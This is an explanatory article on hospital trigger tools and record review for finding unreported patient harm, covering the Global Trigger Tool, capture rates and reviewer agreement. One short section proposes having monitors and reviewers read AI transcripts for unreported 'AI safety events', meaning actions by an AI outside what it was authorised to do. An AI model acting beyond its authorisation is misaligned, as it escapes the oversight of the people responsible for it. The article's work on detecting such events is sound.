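# Trigger tools and record review for finding unreported harm, from hospitals to AI labs

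## Why incident reports miss harm, and what record review adds

A trigger tool is a method for measuring how often medical care injures patients. Reviewers draw a sample of patient records, search each one for clues that something may have gone wrong, and read further wherever they find one. Hospitals adopted the method because they had been relying on reports that staff choose to file, which leave out most injuries. AI developers may have a similar problem. Their staff report some of what AI models do wrong, but more of it may sit unread in stored logs. Some developers searched their stored logs in 2026.

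Hospital incident reports can miss harm that leaves a trace in the patient's record. For example, a patient on a surgical ward receives more morphine than she can tolerate. Her breathing slows and the nurse cannot wake her. A doctor orders naloxone, a drug that reverses the effect of opioids within minutes, and she wakes up. The shift is busy and she is fine, so nobody files a report, but her medication chart still records the naloxone.

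Neil, Marcil and colleagues screened 512 charts from the year to November 2010 at two hospitals in Regina, Canada, with 639 beds in total. They found 36 cases in which staff had used naloxone to reverse the toxic effects of opioids given in the hospital. Staff had filed incident reports on two of these cases.

A capture rate is the share of events known from an independent source that also appear in the hospital's own list of incidents. Here it was two in 36, or 5.6 percent. With so few cases the estimate is rough, with a standard 95 percent interval of about 1 to 19 percent. It may also be slightly too high, because the researchers used filed reports as one of several ways to find cases, which made a reported overdose more likely to be counted.

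### Harm, error and what staff report

The woman on the ward suffered a harm event, which is an injury to a patient that results from medical care, whether or not anyone made an error. *IHI Global Trigger Tool for Measuring Adverse Events* (Griffin and Resar, 2009), the manual for the best-known trigger tool, calls this an adverse event. It counts only physical, unintended injuries that require extra monitoring, treatment or time in hospital, or that contribute to a death.

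An error is a failure in the process of care, and harm can occur without one. A panel of three pharmacists judged 29 of the 36 Regina cases preventable. Some of these patients had received two opioids at once, and others had received a miscalculated dose when switching from one opioid to another. The panel found no medication error in the other seven cases, but those patients also needed the antidote. Errors can also occur without harm, as when a pharmacist catches a tenfold overdose before it leaves the dispensary.

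An incident report is a staff member's notice that something went wrong or nearly did. The incident register is the organisation's own list of incidents, drawn from staff reports and any other channel that feeds it. Registers contain far more error than harm. *Introduction to Trigger Tools for Identifying Adverse Events*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), the US non-profit that published Griffin and Resar's manual, gives the rule of thumb that staff report only 10 to 20 percent of errors, and that 90 to 95 percent of those reported cause no harm. On those figures, 1,000 errors would produce 100 to 200 reports, of which 5 to 20 would concern an injured patient. IHI credits the figures only to "public health researchers", so they are best read as an order of magnitude. Sharek (2012), in *The Emergence of the Trigger Tool as the Premier Measurement Strategy*, drew on published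 comparisons to estimate that reports identify 2 to 8 percent of harm events.

Sharek says harm goes unreported because reporting is voluntary and takes time, and because staff often expect punishment to follow. Nurses also report much more than doctors, so the missing reports are not a random sample. Neil and colleagues cite a survey in which most nurses said they report over 80 percent of their own errors, while most physicians said they report under 20 percent. This affects which errors are found, because doctors prescribe drugs and nurses mostly administer them. Studies that rely on incident reports have tended to find most errors in administration, but in Regina the main fault lay in prescribing in 23 of the 29 preventable cases. A hospital that planned its safety work from incident reports could easily retrain the wrong people.

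### Clues in the record

Record review means reading records after the fact to find events, whether or not anyone reported them. Reading every page of every chart is slow, so reviewers look for triggers, which are clues that justify a closer look but do not prove harm. Griffin and Resar list some fifty triggers, including naloxone, very low blood sugar, an unplanned return to surgery and a fall. They advise that a dose of naloxone likely represents harm, except after drug abuse or a self-inflicted overdose.

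Because of that exception, a trigger's value depends on where the patient is. In an emergency department, as the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *IHI Briefing Patient Safety Definitions* points out, naloxone more often treats an overdose that the patient took at home, so it has little value as a trigger there. A qualified reviewer therefore has to read the surrounding record and decide whether the suspected event is real and how severe it is, a step called adjudication.

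Adjudication gives a first measure of how good a trigger is, its positive predictive value, which is the share of triggered records that turn out to mark a real event. Eckstrand, Habib and colleagues (2009), in *Computerized surveillance of opioid-related adverse drug events in perioperative care*, had software at Duke University Hospital raise an alert whenever staff recorded naloxone for a surgical patient. Over a year, 101 alerts concerned patients who had already come out of the operation. A pharmacist read those charts and confirmed 69 as opioid harm, for a positive predictive value of 68.3 percent. The other 32 show how a good clue misfires:

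- Thirteen patients were receiving naloxone as an infusion against itching, and eleven more were on low doses for other reasons.
- Three charts held too little evidence of harm.
- Five patients had come to harm, but the pharmacist could not tie the harm closely enough to an opioid.

If those last five counted as events, the figure would rise to 73 percent with no change in the software or the patients, because positive predictive value depends on how harm is defined.

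Sensitivity, the share of all real events that a method finds, is much harder to measure. Eckstrand and colleagues did not calculate it. To do so, they would have had to check charts without alerts, from among more than 36,000 surgical encounters, for oversedation. A trigger-negative record, one in which no trigger was found, may still contain an event. If the nurse on the surgical ward had spotted the drowsiness early, stopped the morphine and sat with the patient until it wore off, the patient might still have come to harm, but a search for naloxone would have missed her.

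Specialists disagree about how much triggers miss. Sharek, who had helped develop trigger tools for newborn and children's units, rated the sensitivity of the Global Trigger Tool as very good to excellent when judged against detailed expert reading of the same charts. *Protocol for evaluation of the cost-effectiveness of ePrescribing systems* describes triggers as insensitive and says they detect only a small proportion of drug harm. However, Sharek has in mind a trained person with the whole chart and a long list of triggers, while the protocol's example is a search of a pharmacy database for antidotes. A person reading a chart also finds harm that no trigger points to. In *Reflections on the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) Global Trigger Tool*, Resar estimated that this makes up 20 percent of the harm found with the tool, and that reviewers come across it in the discharge codes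 or by "just plain luck". His estimate does not include harm that reviewers missed.

The ePrescribing protocol rejected trigger tools for its study of electronic prescribing because the new system would affect both patients and what the hospital recorded about them. A rise in triggers might therefore reflect only better recording. The same caution applies to any count taken from records, although the protocol accepts that trigger tools can be useful where the record system stays the same.

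### Three places where an event gets lost

Reporting can fail in three ways. Nobody may notice the event. For example, a patient is drowsy after her operation, staff attribute it to the anaesthetic, and the drowsiness passes. Somebody may notice the event but not file a report, as in the opening example. Or the hospital may record the report in its register but not pass it to an outside body, such as a state health department, even though the rules require it to.

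For *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting* (2012), the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) traced 35 harm events through all of these stages. An earlier review of patients' charts had found the events, and state rules required hospitals to report them. The states had received reports of three. Of the other 32, only one appeared in the hospital's own incident reporting system, so 31 were lost inside the hospital and one between the hospital and the state. The sample is small, and over half of it comes from Pennsylvania, which required reports of every event regardless of severity, but the difference between 31 and one is very large.

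The HHS Office of Inspector General concluded that events go unreported mostly because hospitals fail to identify them, and less often because hospitals neglect to report events they know about. Six of the 32 events contributed to a death, and others required life-sustaining treatment, which somebody must have given. Staff saw that the patient was in trouble but did not think of the trouble as caused by care or as something to report. Identifying an event therefore also depends on what staff believe counts as harm. National figures in the office's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* fit this reading. Hospital systems captured an estimated 14 percent of harm events, and most of the rest had not looked reportable to staff.

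Record review can find events that nobody noticed and events that somebody noticed but did not report, as long as care left a trace in the chart. Comparing the chart with the register shows that an event is missing from the register, but reviewers must infer whether anyone noticed it. An order for naloxone is strong evidence that a doctor recognised an overdose, whereas a laboratory value that drifts upward over four days with no comment in the notes suggests that nobody was looking. The chart does not show a failure to tell an outside body. Finding that requires comparing the register with the outside body's files, and chart review adds a list of events that ought to appear in both.

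Record review finds a large part of the harm, but not all of it. At Duke, the researchers did not examine another 318 alerts from naloxone given during surgery, because anaesthetists had seldom written down why they gave it. Griffin and Resar also tell reviewers to leave out harm caused by a failure to give needed care. A stroke caused by untreated high blood pressure does not count, but a brain bleed caused by a blood thinner does. Resar's reason is that a single chart almost never contains the data needed to judge an omission. He also counts harm whether or not it was preventable, because opinions about preventability differ and change, so a rate based on them could not be compared from year to year.

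### From whole charts to triggers

Griffin and Resar trace the idea of a trigger, which predates the tools, to work that Jick published in 1974. But the studies that first established the scale of harm in American hospitals used a more labor-intensive method. In the Harvard Medical Practice Study, published in 1991, clinicians reviewed patients' charts in two stages and found 3.7 harm events per 100 admissions. A later study in Utah and Colorado found 2.9. Sharek credits this approach with showing how large the risks were, but lists its drawbacks as a routine measure: it took a lot of skilled time, definitions of harm varied, and the notes were often incomplete or contradictory.

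Computers could reduce the number of records that people had to read. In *Computerized surveillance of adverse drug events in hospital patients*, Classen, Pestotnik and Evans (1991) describe how they extended the clinical information system at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City to apply rules to patient data as they came in. The system flagged patients who received naloxone or the antihistamine diphenhydramine, or who had certain laboratory results, and a clinical pharmacist then evaluated each case. They ran it on every patient admitted over 18 months. The system dealt only with harm from drugs, and it needed software that few hospitals then had or could afford to build.

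The IHI adapted the rules so that people could use them on paper. Griffin and Resar give two starting dates for this work, 1999 in one place and May 2000 in another. The later date refers to a group of 30 physicians, pharmacists, nurses, statisticians and others who were trying to design a medication system ten times safer than those in use and needed a way to measure their progress. Their trigger tool for drug harm came first, and versions for intensive care and other areas followed. In 2003 Resar, Rozich and Classen described a wider move in patient safety from analysing errors to tracking the events linked to harm, in *Methodology and rationale for the measurement of harm with trigger tools*. Late that year the IHI combined the separate lists into the Global Trigger Tool, which covers most adult inpatients.

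Studies using the Global Trigger Tool found roughly ten times as much harm as the Harvard study, with between 25 and 49 harm events per 100 admissions in the American studies that Sharek cites. A good part of the increase probably comes from a lower threshold for counting harm, which includes temporary injuries that needed only some intervention, rather than from more dangerous care.

### Transcripts as records

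AI developers keep records that resemble hospital charts in some respects. A run is one session in which an AI model works on a task, in training, testing or use. Its transcript is the stored record of that session: the instructions, the model's written reasoning where the developer keeps it, the actions and their results. A monitor is an automated system, often itself an AI model, that reads transcripts and flags suspect ones, much like the rules at LDS Hospital. Reviewers would look for AI safety events, meaning significant actions by an AI system outside what it was authorised to do, or harm that it causes. No definition is settled, and the hospital figures suggest that the count will depend heavily on which one people adopt. There are many transcripts to sample, since Anthropic, one of the large developers, reviewed 141,006 past runs in a single exercise. Could AI developers use a sample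 of transcripts to estimate how many events went unreported, as hospitals did with charts?

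## How a Global Trigger Tool review is carried out

A hospital that uses the Global Trigger Tool reviews ten patient records every two weeks. Two clinicians search each record separately for triggers and compare their findings, and a physician makes the final decision on each suspected harm event. Griffin and Resar estimate that a batch takes each clinician three hours or more and the physician half an hour. They wanted a rate of harm that a hospital could follow over the years, and they accept that reviewers will not find every event in a record.

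### Which records, and how many

A record is eligible if the patient was 18 or older and spent at least 24 hours as an inpatient, and if the hospital has completed the discharge summary and coding. Reviewers exclude psychiatric and rehabilitation patients because the list has no triggers for them. Women who gave birth are eligible, but reviewers do not count harm to their newborns. One trigger is readmission within 30 days, so reviewers have to wait 30 days after discharge before reading a record. For example, a team that meets in December reads the records of patients discharged in October.

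Hospital staff draw the ten records at random, with a few spares in case one is ineligible. Every record should have the same chance of selection, and the list must include patients who died. Griffin and Resar suggest taking every tenth discharge from a printed list, or picking a random digit from 1 to 9 and pulling ten records whose numbers end in that digit. The second method would never select a record whose number ends in zero, so a hospital should draw from 0 to 9 instead. A small rural hospital with fewer than ten inpatients in two weeks reads all their records. A hospital with staff to spare can read 40 records a month instead of 20, but Griffin and Resar see little benefit in reading more than that.

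### Two readers and a time limit

Both readers need a clinical background and should be familiar with the hospital's records. Experienced nurses have done best. Each reads all ten records, because two people find different events. Griffin and Resar estimate that one reader catches about 75 percent of the events, and that most of those the second reader adds are less severe. New readers train on five real but incomplete patient records, which IHI chose to illustrate particular points. They then practise on a batch of records from their own hospital and leave those results out of the data.

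Reviewers begin with the discharge codes, where trained coders have already marked infections and complications. They then read, in order, the discharge summary, the medication record, the laboratory results, the prescribers' orders, the operating notes, the nursing notes and the physicians' progress notes. If time remains, they look at the rest of the record.

Reviewers spend at most 20 minutes on each record, however thick it is, so they may not finish the longest ones. In early tests without this limit, reviewers tended to pick thin records, which would have left out patients with long stays and spoiled the random sample. The limit removes the reason to avoid thick records, but reviewers will probably miss some of the harm in them, and the patients with the longest stays have had the most time to come to harm. Griffin and Resar say that experienced reviewers find almost all events above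 the mildest category, but only in records they can finish within the limit.

The time limit also keeps the list of triggers short. Resar considers a trigger good if a reader can find it quickly and can quickly confirm or dismiss it as a sign of harm. He cares less about how many events each trigger catches or how often it gives a false alarm, because readers can find the same event in several ways.

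Hospitals do not always follow this procedure. Gutiérrez-Mendoza, Manias and Nicholson (2025), in *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients*, collected 100 studies, of which 75 used the Global Trigger Tool. Six of the 100 had a single reader. Of the 46 that reported a time limit, about four in five used 20 minutes, and the rest used limits from 15 to 45 minutes. Few studies used the full set of triggers. Published rates attributed to the Global Trigger Tool can therefore come from rather different reviews.

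### The triggers

The list has 53 triggers in six modules. Readers check every record against the Cares and Medication modules, and use each of the other four only for patients who had the kind of care it covers.

| Module | Triggers | Examples, with the harm they may point to |
|---|---|---|
| Cares | 15 | Blood transfusion (bleeding from surgery or a blood thinner); a fall (an injury); readmission within 30 days (an infection that appeared at home) |
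| Medication | 13 | Naloxone (too much opioid); vitamin K (bleeding from too much blood thinner); an abrupt stop to a drug (a bad reaction) |
| Surgical | 11 | Return to the operating room (internal bleeding); an unplanned X-ray during or just after surgery (an instrument left inside) |
| Intensive care | 4 | Pneumonia that begins in the unit (an infection acquired in hospital); a new breathing tube (too much sedative) |
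| Perinatal | 8 | A severe tear during birth (a harm event in itself); loss of more than 500 ml of blood in a vaginal birth (haemorrhage) |
| Emergency department | 2 | Return within 48 hours (a drug reaction); more than six hours in the department (a fall or other complication there) |

Most of these triggers are actions staff took to correct a problem, or test results outside the normal range. Hardly any are errors themselves. A chart seldom records that somebody gave the wrong dose, but it will include the antidote, because staff have to record the drugs they give. Laboratory results also enter the record, even if nobody reacts to them. Griffin and Resar note that reports of bedside procedures in intensive care commonly leave out complications, which may show up only in the extra care the patient then needed.

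As with naloxone at Duke, staff also do these things for reasons unrelated to harm. Diphenhydramine treats allergic reactions, but doctors also prescribe it for sleep and hay fever. A patient may go to intensive care after surgery because something went wrong, or because that is routine after the operation. Readers therefore find many more triggers than events.

Hospitals may change the list of triggers. For example, a hospital that treats allergic reactions with another drug can substitute that drug for diphenhydramine. The UK version of Griffin and Resar's manual restored three triggers, and the 2009 edition dropped several surgical triggers that had not proved useful. Griffin and Resar say that such changes do not affect a hospital's earlier data, because hospitals count events, not triggers. This is true only if reviewers would have found the same events with either list.

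### One record from trigger to decision

Suppose a 72-year-old woman with diabetes has a hip replacement and goes home after nine days. Her discharge codes list no complications. The reviewer sees in the laboratory results that her haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, fell from 12.4 to 8.6 grams per decilitre in two days, a drop of 31 percent. Any drop of 25 percent or more is a trigger. The orders also include a blood transfusion, which is another trigger.

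Surgeons expect some blood loss in a hip operation, so the reader turns to the notes from those days. A surgeon has written that the patient developed a large haematoma (a pool of blood in the tissue) around the wound while on a blood thinner and had to stay three extra days. The reader records one harm event with two triggers.

The laboratory results also show a blood glucose of 46 milligrams per decilitre early one morning, which is a trigger because it is below 50. But the nursing notes say the patient felt well and ate her breakfast, so this is a false alarm. Griffin and Resar count a low reading without symptoms as a risk of harm rather than actual harm. They treat a test showing dangerously slow clotting the same way if the patient never bleeds.

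While looking for signs of low blood sugar, the reader finds a nurse's entry about the second night. The patient was confused, the nurse put it down to a new sleeping tablet, and the doctor halved the dose. No trigger on the list covers this, but the reader counts the event anyway and enters it under "Other". One of the training records contains a similar case, in which a 74-year-old woman with a fractured vertebra became confused. Her carers suspected a drug but could not decide which of three was responsible. Griffin and Resar count this as an event and tell readers to take such statements in the notes at face value.

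The other reader has found the haematoma but missed the confusion. The two talk it over, agree on two events and enter them on a summary sheet. The physician, who makes the final decision, works from that sheet and consults the chart only if a question comes up. She might ask whether the haematoma or something else kept the patient in hospital, since that affects the event's severity rating.

Reviewers often have to decide whether the treatment or the disease caused an injury. If a patient with chronic lung disease stops breathing, they count it if staff gave him too much sedative, but not if the disease got worse. In doubtful cases, Griffin and Resar suggest that reviewers ask whether they would be happy if the event had happened to them.

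Judging what counts as harm is most subjective for small injuries. Griffin and Resar do not count one or two bouts of nausea that respond to treatment, but in a training record about a woman with an ovarian cyst, they count nausea that lasted about two days. Each hospital's team has to decide which cases between those two count as harm, and Griffin and Resar admit that this leeway will lead some people to question the measurement. They think experience and the physician's oversight keep it reasonable.

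### Five categories of harm

Reviewers put each event in one of five categories, E to I. Griffin and Resar adapted the scale from an American index of medication errors and dropped categories A to D, which describe errors that did no harm and situations that could lead to error. They also removed the references to error from the categories that remained:

- E is temporary harm that required intervention, like the confusion that made the doctor halve a dose.
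- F is temporary harm that brought the patient into hospital or prolonged the stay, like the haematoma.
- G is permanent harm.
- H is harm that required intervention to sustain life.
- I is death, if the event contributed to it.

The letters do not form a strict ranking, because a patient may recover fully from a category H event within days, while category G harm is permanent.

Category H needs a further rule, because a doctor could argue that antibiotics for almost any serious infection save a life. Experienced reviewers reserve the category for treatment that the patient needs within about an hour to survive. In one training record, a 45-year-old man had heart valve surgery. Staff removed his breathing tube while the drugs still affected him, carbon dioxide built up in his blood, and they had to put the tube back. This event is category H, and his nausea after the same operation is category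 E.

### Why reviewers count harm and not error

Reviewers count harm whether or not it was preventable, because opinions about preventability change. Griffin and Resar argue that an event nobody can prevent today may be "only an innovation away" from being preventable. Suppose a hospital regards a type of wound infection as unavoidable and leaves it out of the count. Later, a new dressing prevents most of these infections. The few that still occur now look preventable, so reviewers start counting them, and the recorded rate of harm rises even though fewer patients are getting infected.

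Griffin and Resar also hope that counting injuries will change how a hospital talks about safety. People respond to an error by asking who made it, but an injury is a clear outcome that clinicians and managers can both take seriously, and it can lead them to look at how the whole system works.

This choice has two drawbacks. Managers cannot tell from the rate how much of the harm they could avoid, and new reviewers tend to miss category E events because clinicians have long seen many of them as known risks of treatment.

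The count also includes harm that began elsewhere. In another training record, a 48-year-old man was admitted with a blood clot in his lung after earlier prostate surgery. The admitting hospital counts the event wherever he had the operation, because the aim is to measure what the patient went through. Griffin and Resar say that harm already present on admission makes up less than 10 percent of what reviewers find, and advise hospitals to track it separately.

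Besides the missing data, Resar's other reason for leaving out harm from care not given is that such findings are "very accusatory". But reviewers still count some of this harm. If staff forget the treatment that prevents blood clots and no clot forms, there is no event. If a clot does form in hospital, reviewers will usually count it, whether or not staff gave the treatment. They also count a pressure ulcer that develops in hospital, even though it may come from a failure to turn the patient often enough. Harm from neglect is therefore counted when it is an injury on the list, but not when it looks like the patient's own disease, for example when a patient with pneumonia gets worse for hours before anyone responds.

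### Three ways to state the rate

Suppose that the 20 records for one month cover 110 days in hospital, and that reviewers find seven events in five of the patients. Griffin and Resar give three measures:

- Events per 1,000 patient days: 7 ÷ 110 × 1,000 = 63.6
- Events per 100 admissions: 7 ÷ 20 × 100 = 35
- Percentage of admissions with an event: 5 ÷ 20 × 100 = 25

*IHI Global Trigger Tool for Measuring Adverse Events* recommends tracking harm over time as a rate per 1,000 patient days. Patients who stay longer have more chances to come to harm, and this measure accounts for that, but it also changes when stays get shorter or longer. If the same 20 patients had gone home sooner and spent a total of only 90 days in hospital, the same seven injuries would give a rate of 77.8.

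The rate per 100 admissions does not have this problem, and hospital leaders find it easier to grasp. The percentage is the simplest measure but does not count repeated harm to the same patient. If the hospital had prevented two of the seven events, so that each of the five patients suffered only one, the percentage would still be 25. The other measures would fall to 45.5 per 1,000 patient days and 25 per 100 admissions.

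Griffin and Resar report that hospitals typically find about 90 events per 1,000 patient days and 40 per 100 admissions, and that 30 to 35 percent of admissions have at least one event. The example hospital is below all three figures, but one month of data is not enough to show that it is safer than most.

### Why one month's figure means little

The Institute for Healthcare Improvement advises hospitals to track the results of all its trigger tools over time. For the Global Trigger Tool, hospitals use a run chart, which is a line graph of the rate over time. They review ten records every two weeks, and each batch adds one point to the chart. Resar usually discounts the first four to six points, when the reviewers are still learning. Griffin and Resar tell hospitals to draw no conclusions before they have 12 points, which takes about six months, and say that experienced hospitals recommend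 24.

The reason is chance. If a hospital's true rate is 40 events per 100 admissions, a batch of ten records will contain four events on average, but nearly half of batches will contain two or fewer, or six or more. The measured rate can easily go from 20 to 60 per 100 admissions in two weeks with no change in care. For the month with seven events in 110 patient days, a standard 95 percent interval runs from about 26 to 131 events per 1,000 patient days. That is probably too narrow, because it treats events as independent, but some patients suffer several.

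Chance has less effect on the overall rate as batches accumulate. After 24 batches, a hospital with the same true rate would expect 96 events in 240 records, and chance would rarely move that total by more than about 20 percent. The run chart also shows patterns that a single figure cannot. A common rule treats six points in a row on the same side of the median as a sign of real change. If nothing has changed, any given six points in a row will all fall on one side only about one time in 32.

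Griffin and Resar write that it is "not uncommon" for a hospital to find no events in its first two reviews. They suggest that this may be luck, or that the readers may have missed some events in category E. If 30 percent of admissions involve harm, the probability of drawing 20 records without any is less than one in a thousand, so missed events are the better explanation unless the hospital is much safer than most.

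Missouri Baptist Medical Center in St. Louis shows what a longer series can and cannot support. Its reviewers read 20 records a month from October 2003, and Griffin and Resar give the yearly rates per 1,000 patient days:

| Year | Events per 1,000 patient days |
|---|---|
| 2004 | over 90 |
| 2005 | 29.1 |
| 2006 | 22.0 |
| 2007 | 20.5 |
| 2008 | 31 |

The drop after 2004 is far too large to be luck, and the same clinicians did the reviews throughout. It does not prove that the hospital's safety work caused the improvement, because there was no comparison hospital and the reviewers could have become stricter about what they counted. The hospital attributed the rise in 2008 to events that happened before admission, but chance alone could have produced it. At 240 records a year, with stays of a little over four days, the rates amount to roughly 21 events in 2007 and 32 in 2008.

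Griffin and Resar warn hospitals not to use the results to compare themselves with each other, because reviewers differ in skill and in how they apply the method. They assume the bias within one hospital stays about the same from year to year. If reviewers always miss a third of the events, every point on the run chart will be too low, but the chart will still show correctly whether harm is rising or falling. To estimate how many events staff leave unreported, a hospital also needs an accurate count of events, so it is important to know how many the reviewers miss.

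## How reliably triggers and reviewers find harm

To learn how much harm reviewers miss, someone has to reread the same records more thoroughly. In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (2011), Classen, Resar and colleagues compared the Global Trigger Tool with two other ways of finding harm at three American hospitals, and arranged such a rereading at one of them.

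### Three methods on the same admissions

The researchers took a random sample of 795 adults who spent more than a day in one of three large teaching hospitals with well-established safety programmes in October 2004. One team of four reviewers and two physicians applied the trigger tool to every record. For comparison, the researchers collected events reported by staff and ran the Patient Safety Indicators, a set of rules from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality for searching discharge codes for likely complications.

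| Category of harm | Trigger tool | Patient Safety Indicators | Staff reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| E (temporary, needed intervention) | 204 | 23 | 0 |
| F (temporary, caused or prolonged a stay) | 124 | 7 | 2 |
| G (permanent) | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| H (needed intervention to sustain life) | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| I (contributed to death) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| All | 354 | 35 | 4 |

The total was 393 events, or 49 per 100 admissions, and a third of admissions had at least one. Reviewers using the trigger tool found 90 percent of the events, the indicators found 9 percent, and staff had reported 1 percent. The trigger tool therefore found ten times as many events as the indicators, which matches the "ten times" in the title, and nearly ninety times as many as staff had reported. Most of the harm was temporary, with 360 of the 393 events in categories E and F.

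The 393 events are the total for the three methods combined, so they leave out any harm that all three missed. Sharek and the Health Quality & Safety Commission's *The global trigger tool* (2016), an evidence review from New Zealand, both mistake this total for the result of a full reading of the records, which would make the tool's sensitivity 90 percent.

The three columns also add up to 393, so no event appears in more than one of them. Trigger tool reviewers start with the same discharge codes that the indicators search, so the two methods probably found some of the same events, and the researchers credited each shared event to a single method. The table would then undercount what at least one of the methods found. If instead no two methods found the same event, the reviewers missed all four events that staff had reported and half of the eight events that contributed to a death.

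### How much the reviewers missed

At one hospital (hospital A in the paper), a separate team led by a physician read each patient's complete record, longer health history, and the hospital's financial and administrative files. Classen and colleagues used this team's findings as a stand-in for the truth to calculate each method's sensitivity (the share of harmed patients it identified) and specificity (the share of unharmed patients it did not flag).

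| Method at hospital A | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Global Trigger Tool | 94.9% | 100% |
| Utah/Missouri classification (a longer list of discharge codes) | 46.6% | 90.1% |
| Patient Safety Indicators | 5.8% | 98.5% |
| Staff reports | 0% | 100% |

The trigger tool's apparently excellent sensitivity is the share of harmed patients it finds, not the share of harmful events. A patient with three events counts as found if the reviewers noticed one of them. If ten patients had three events each and the reviewers found one per patient, sensitivity would be 100 percent by patient and 33 percent by event. Estimating how many events go unreported requires the figure by event.

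The result also comes from a single hospital. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement paid for part of the study, and all the researchers had ties to the institute, including Griffin and Resar, who wrote the tool's manual.

Results from North Carolina were much less favourable. Sharek, Parry and colleagues (2011) tested the tool at ten hospitals there in *Performance Characteristics of a Methodology to Quantify Adverse Events over Time*. According to the Health Quality & Safety Commission, internal reviewers had a sensitivity of 49 percent and a specificity of 94 percent on a set of 202 records, while external reviewers had 34 and 93 percent. Nobody read these records in full for the comparison, so the true sensitivity could be lower. Sharek cites this study and the one by Classen and colleagues when he rates the tool's sensitivity as very good to excellent, but 49 percent does not fit that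 description.

Part of the gap may exist because Classen and colleagues had one team review everything, while the North Carolina hospitals used their own staff, which is closer to how hospitals normally use the tool. A hospital starting a review programme should probably not assume it will find 95 percent of the harm.

Individual triggers are far less reliable than the whole procedure. The Health Quality & Safety Commission reports that Kennerly and colleagues studied 16,172 admissions at eight American hospitals and found that 17 percent of triggers were linked to harm. Four of the triggers always marked an event and four never did. A trigger's reliability can also vary widely between places. Mechanical ventilation marked harm 7 percent of the time in that study and 82 percent in another.

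Reviewers who look only where triggers point can also miss most of the harm. In *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients*, Klopotowska and colleagues (2013) had experts check 25 patients' charts with triggers and then read further. The experts found 34 drug injuries, and 24 of them, or 71 percent, had no trigger. Resar estimated that 20 percent of the harm found with the Global Trigger Tool has no trigger. Klopotowska's study covered only older patients and drug injuries, so the share without a trigger may be lower elsewhere.

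### Ten hospitals over six years

Landrigan, Parry and colleagues (2010), in *Temporal trends in rates of patient harm resulting from medical care*, used the tool to find out whether a decade of safety campaigns had made hospitals safer. They chose ten North Carolina hospitals at random and sampled 100 admissions per quarter from 2002 to 2007. Nurses from inside and outside the hospitals read the records in random order. If they had started with 2002 and become stricter as they went, harm would have seemed to rise even if care had stayed the same.

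The Health Quality & Safety Commission gives the results as 25 harm events per 100 admissions, or 57 per 1,000 patient days, in 2,341 admissions. Eighteen percent of the patients had at least one event. Classen and colleagues note that the rate did not change over the six years, despite considerable effort in the state. However, the sample was too small to rule out a modest improvement. With about 100 events a year, chance could easily hide a steady fall of 4 percent a year, or nearly a fifth over the period.

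*The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (Bates, Levine and colleagues, 2023) used a trigger method on a random sample of 2018 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals. Agarwala's summary of the paper reports that 23.6 percent of the 2,809 admissions sampled involved at least one harm event. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, gives a total of 978 events, which works out to about 35 per 100 admissions. Drugs caused 39 percent of the events, and surgery and other procedures caused 30 percent.

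Reviewers judged about a quarter of the events preventable. PSNet's *The safety of inpatient health care* (2023) reports that about 7 percent of admissions had a preventable event, and about 1 percent had a preventable event that was serious or worse. The same records can therefore support a harm rate of about 24, 7 or 1 percent of admissions, depending on whether one counts all events, preventable events, or only preventable events that were serious or worse.

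The studies found 49 events per 100 admissions at the three hospitals in 2004, 25 in North Carolina and 35 in Massachusetts in 2018. These rates don't show whether care was safer in one place or year than another, because the studies covered different patients and used different reviewers, and reviewers often disagree about the same record.

### Measuring agreement between reviewers

Two people who judge the same records will agree on many of them by luck, especially if most of the records contain no harm. Researchers usually correct for this with a statistic called Cohen's kappa. Suppose two nurses read the same 100 records and decide for each one whether the patient suffered a harm event:

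| | Second nurse: harm | Second nurse: no harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nurse: harm | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| First nurse: no harm | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The nurses agree on 80 records. Each of them saw harm in 30 percent of the records. If each had picked those records at random, both would have picked the same record about 9 times (30 percent of 30) and both would have passed over the same record about 49 times (70 percent of 70). They would have agreed on 58 records by luck. Kappa is the agreement beyond luck, as a share of the most that was possible:

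kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Development of a trigger tool to identify harmful incidents, no harm incidents*, a study of ambulance care, uses the customary labels of fair (0.21 to 0.40), moderate (0.41 to 0.60), substantial (0.61 to 0.80) and almost perfect. The two nurses' agreement is "moderate" on this scale, but both saw harm in only half of the 40 records where at least one of them did.

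Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is very high. In *Application of the emergency medical services trigger tool to measure adverse events*, two readers checked 710 ambulance records. For one trigger they agreed on 97.5 percent of the records, but kappa was only 0.297. These figures imply that at least one reader marked the trigger in about 22 records and both marked it in about four, so nearly all their agreement was on records that neither marked.

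Some researchers think kappa is too harsh in such cases and also report an adjusted version, which assumes that two readers would agree on half of the records by chance, however rare the trigger is. *The Harvard medical practice study trigger system performance in deceased patients* reports an average kappa of 0.39 for individual triggers when different nurses read the same records, and 0.78 after the adjustment. The adjusted figure gives nurses more credit for agreeing that a trigger is absent, so the lower figure is more useful to a hospital that wants to know whether two nurses would find the same harm.

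In 17 studies of agreement collected by the Health Quality & Safety Commission, kappas for reviewers within the same organisation ran from 0.24 to 0.94. *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools* (Eggenschwiler, Rutjes and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical range of 0.34 to 0.89 for the Global Trigger Tool, with a mean of 0.65. In North Carolina, kappas were 0.64 to 0.93 for the inside reviewers and 0.40 to 0.72 for the outside reviewers.

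The highest and lowest kappas suggest what helps reviewers agree. The 0.94 came from two pharmacists in France who worked from a flow chart. The 0.24 came from Klopotowska and colleagues, who had two teams judge the same 25 patients. That estimate is so imprecise that the teams may have agreed no more often than they would by chance. When one of the teams judged the patients again a year later, its kappa with its earlier decisions was 0.74. Training also helps. In a 2008 test that the New Zealand review describes, reviewers' kappas ranged from −0.08 to 0.51 before training and from 0.16 to 0.70 afterwards.

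### What reviewers disagree about

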